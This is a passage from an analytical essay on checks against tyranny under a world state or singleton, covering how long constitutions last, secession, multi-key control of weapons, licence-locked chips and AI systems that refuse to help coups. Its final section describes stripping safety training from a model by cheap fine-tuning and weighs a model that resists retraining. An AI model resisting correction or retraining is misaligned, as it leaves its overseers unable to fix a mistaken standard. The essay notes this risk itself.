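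An unamendable clause can also protect a wrong, as the proposed Corwin Amendment would have protected slavery. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law is probably about as good as such a clause can be, because it fixes broad principles and leaves the details open. But even the principle of democracy might prove too narrow for a world state that had to decide whether copied minds could vote.

### How long constitutions last

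Written protections have usually been short-lived. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, their 2009 book, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. If the risk of ending were constant, it would be about 3.6 per cent a year, nearly twice the rate at which post-war monarchies ended.

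They trace most replacements to leaders who want more power than the constitution gives them. A war or an economic crisis makes breaking the constitution's limits more tempting. A leader who expects courts and rivals to enforce the limits will probably respect them or try to change them legally. If amendment is easy, he will amend the constitution instead of replacing it.

According to the book, constitutions last longer if they are detailed and easy to amend, and if many groups help write and approve them. Life expectancy ranges from 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions to 69 for the most inclusive. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) describes a paper in which Ginsburg and Melton attribute the survival of Norway's constitution, then 200 years old, mainly to how easily Norwegians can change it. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years.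 The United States Constitution is the main exception to the pattern. It is hard to amend, fairly vague, and the work of a small elite, but judges have probably kept it in force by reinterpreting it.

These findings are less encouraging for a world state than they seem. If flexible constitutions survive because ambitious leaders can alter them to suit themselves, a constitution that let its ruler remove every limit on his power might last a very long time. How long a constitution lasts is also a poor guide to how people live under it. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2007, but Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout. Chile, by contrast, kept General Pinochet's 1980 constitution when it became a democracy, though with significant amendments.

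Countries often correct their biggest mistakes by replacing their constitutions. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between an amended text and its earlier version, but only 0.53 between a new constitution and its predecessor. A world order that allowed amendment but not replacement might be able to make only small corrections. It would also have no foreign wars, which have helped bring down both good and bad constitutions.

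### Different regions and the right to leave

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep different kinds of society in different regions. People could then see how other policies worked and move to the places they preferred. Being able to move can do a great deal of good within a single country. Between about 1910 and 1970, some six million black Americans moved to other parts of the United States from the South, where state laws segregated them and kept most of them from voting.

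The central government could disable this protection by passing a law that applied everywhere. In 1850 the United States Congress did so with the Fugitive Slave Act, which required officials in free states to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. Many of those people had to go on to Canada, but people under a world state would have no other country to escape to.

A right for whole regions to secede would be a stronger protection if they could use it. Britain left the European Union in 2020 under a treaty article that lets any member withdraw, and the Union had no army to stop it. The Soviet constitution also gave each republic the right to secede, but Moscow blockaded Lithuania after it declared independence in 1990. The following January, Soviet troops killed more than a dozen people in Vilnius.

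A right to leave would make tyranny easier to escape, but a region could be sure of leaving only if it had armed forces strong enough to resist the centre. A central authority that couldn't stop its regions from breaking away with their armies would hardly be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since it couldn't prevent threats to its supremacy. It also couldn't stop a region that had left from building the dangerous technologies that, under the vulnerable world hypothesis, a singleton is supposed to control.

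One compromise would be to let regions control everything except a few weapons, which central inspectors could still search for after a region had left. Whoever controlled the inspectors could then override the right to leave by claiming to have found such weapons.

### Dividing force and computing

In his 2026 essay, Dean Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for limits that exist only on paper. He wants real power to check power, and says that where the world does need collective action, it should be "as narrow and modest as possible". Bostrom's argument is also narrow, since it supports only the ability to suppress activities that nearly everyone strongly rejects. But a system that can find every secret bomb-maker can also find every secret political meeting, so narrow aims may still require very broad powers.

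Bostrom suggests limiting those powers by designing the surveillance system to work only with the permission of several independent parties. The same could apply to weapons. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control. If any three keys are enough, he has about a 0.9 per cent chance of getting them. If all five are necessary, his chance falls to 1 in 100,000, but any one body can then block a legitimate use. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing to respond in an emergency, the system will fail 41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent when three keys are enough.

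These figures assume that the bodies are independent, which they won't be if the same ruler appoints them all. Bostrom cites reports that the leaders of the August 1991 Moscow coup at one point held all three briefcases that controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Enough keyholders acting together could disable the arrangement, and so could the engineers who built the locks.

A ruler could also avoid the locks by building new weapons without them, so control of weapons production would have to be divided too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. If regions kept that division under a world government, neither the centre nor any one region could equip an army of machines alone. At present a single Dutch company, ASML, makes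 all the machines that print the most advanced chips. A central government could undermine the division by stockpiling chips or moving the factories, but building new factories would take several years, and the regions might notice in time. The division therefore has to be in place before the centre has automated forces that could seize the factories.

### Agreements that expire

An agreement with an expiry date ends unless its members renew it, so the people who want to keep it have to persuade the others. A world authority could be required to win a new mandate every thirty years. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which came into force in 1970, worked roughly like this. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which shows that members can also vote to give up their chance to reconsider.

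Expiry dates also end good agreements. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed only one extension. When that ran out in February 2026, the last binding limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals ended. If a world authority's mandate lapsed during a dispute, the world might be left exposed to the weapons the authority had been set up to control.

Whoever commands the armed forces when a singleton's powers are due to expire can ignore the expiry date. The 1933 law that let Hitler's government legislate by itself was due to expire after four years. The Reichstag, which by then contained only his supporters, renewed it twice, and in 1943 he extended it by decree.

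Hardware might make it harder for a ruler to ignore the date his mandate expires. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described AI chips that would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licences. If several independent bodies had to approve each renewal, a ruler who overstayed his mandate would gradually lose the use of his chips. Manufacturers could defeat this protection by making chips without the licence lock, and a skilled attacker might be able to break it.

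### Machines that refuse

If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, they could also refuse orders, as soldiers and officials can. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed in 2025 that AI systems should refuse to help with coups. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a document on how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic compares the models to the many people whose help has always been needed to seize power, and asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately.

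Such refusals could work against an outsider or a junior official, but anyone who can retrain a system can remove them. In 2023 researchers largely removed the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, by training it further on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Later models have better defences against customers who try this, but those defences don't stop the company that owns the model, a government that takes over the company, or a thief who copies the weights.

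A model that resisted retraining would solve this problem, but nobody could correct it if its standard for a legitimate government was wrong. It might then defend a tyrant who had come to power by the proper procedure against the people trying to remove him. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any retraining would allow corrections without letting any one body remove the refusal, though the bodies could still remove it if they all agreed.
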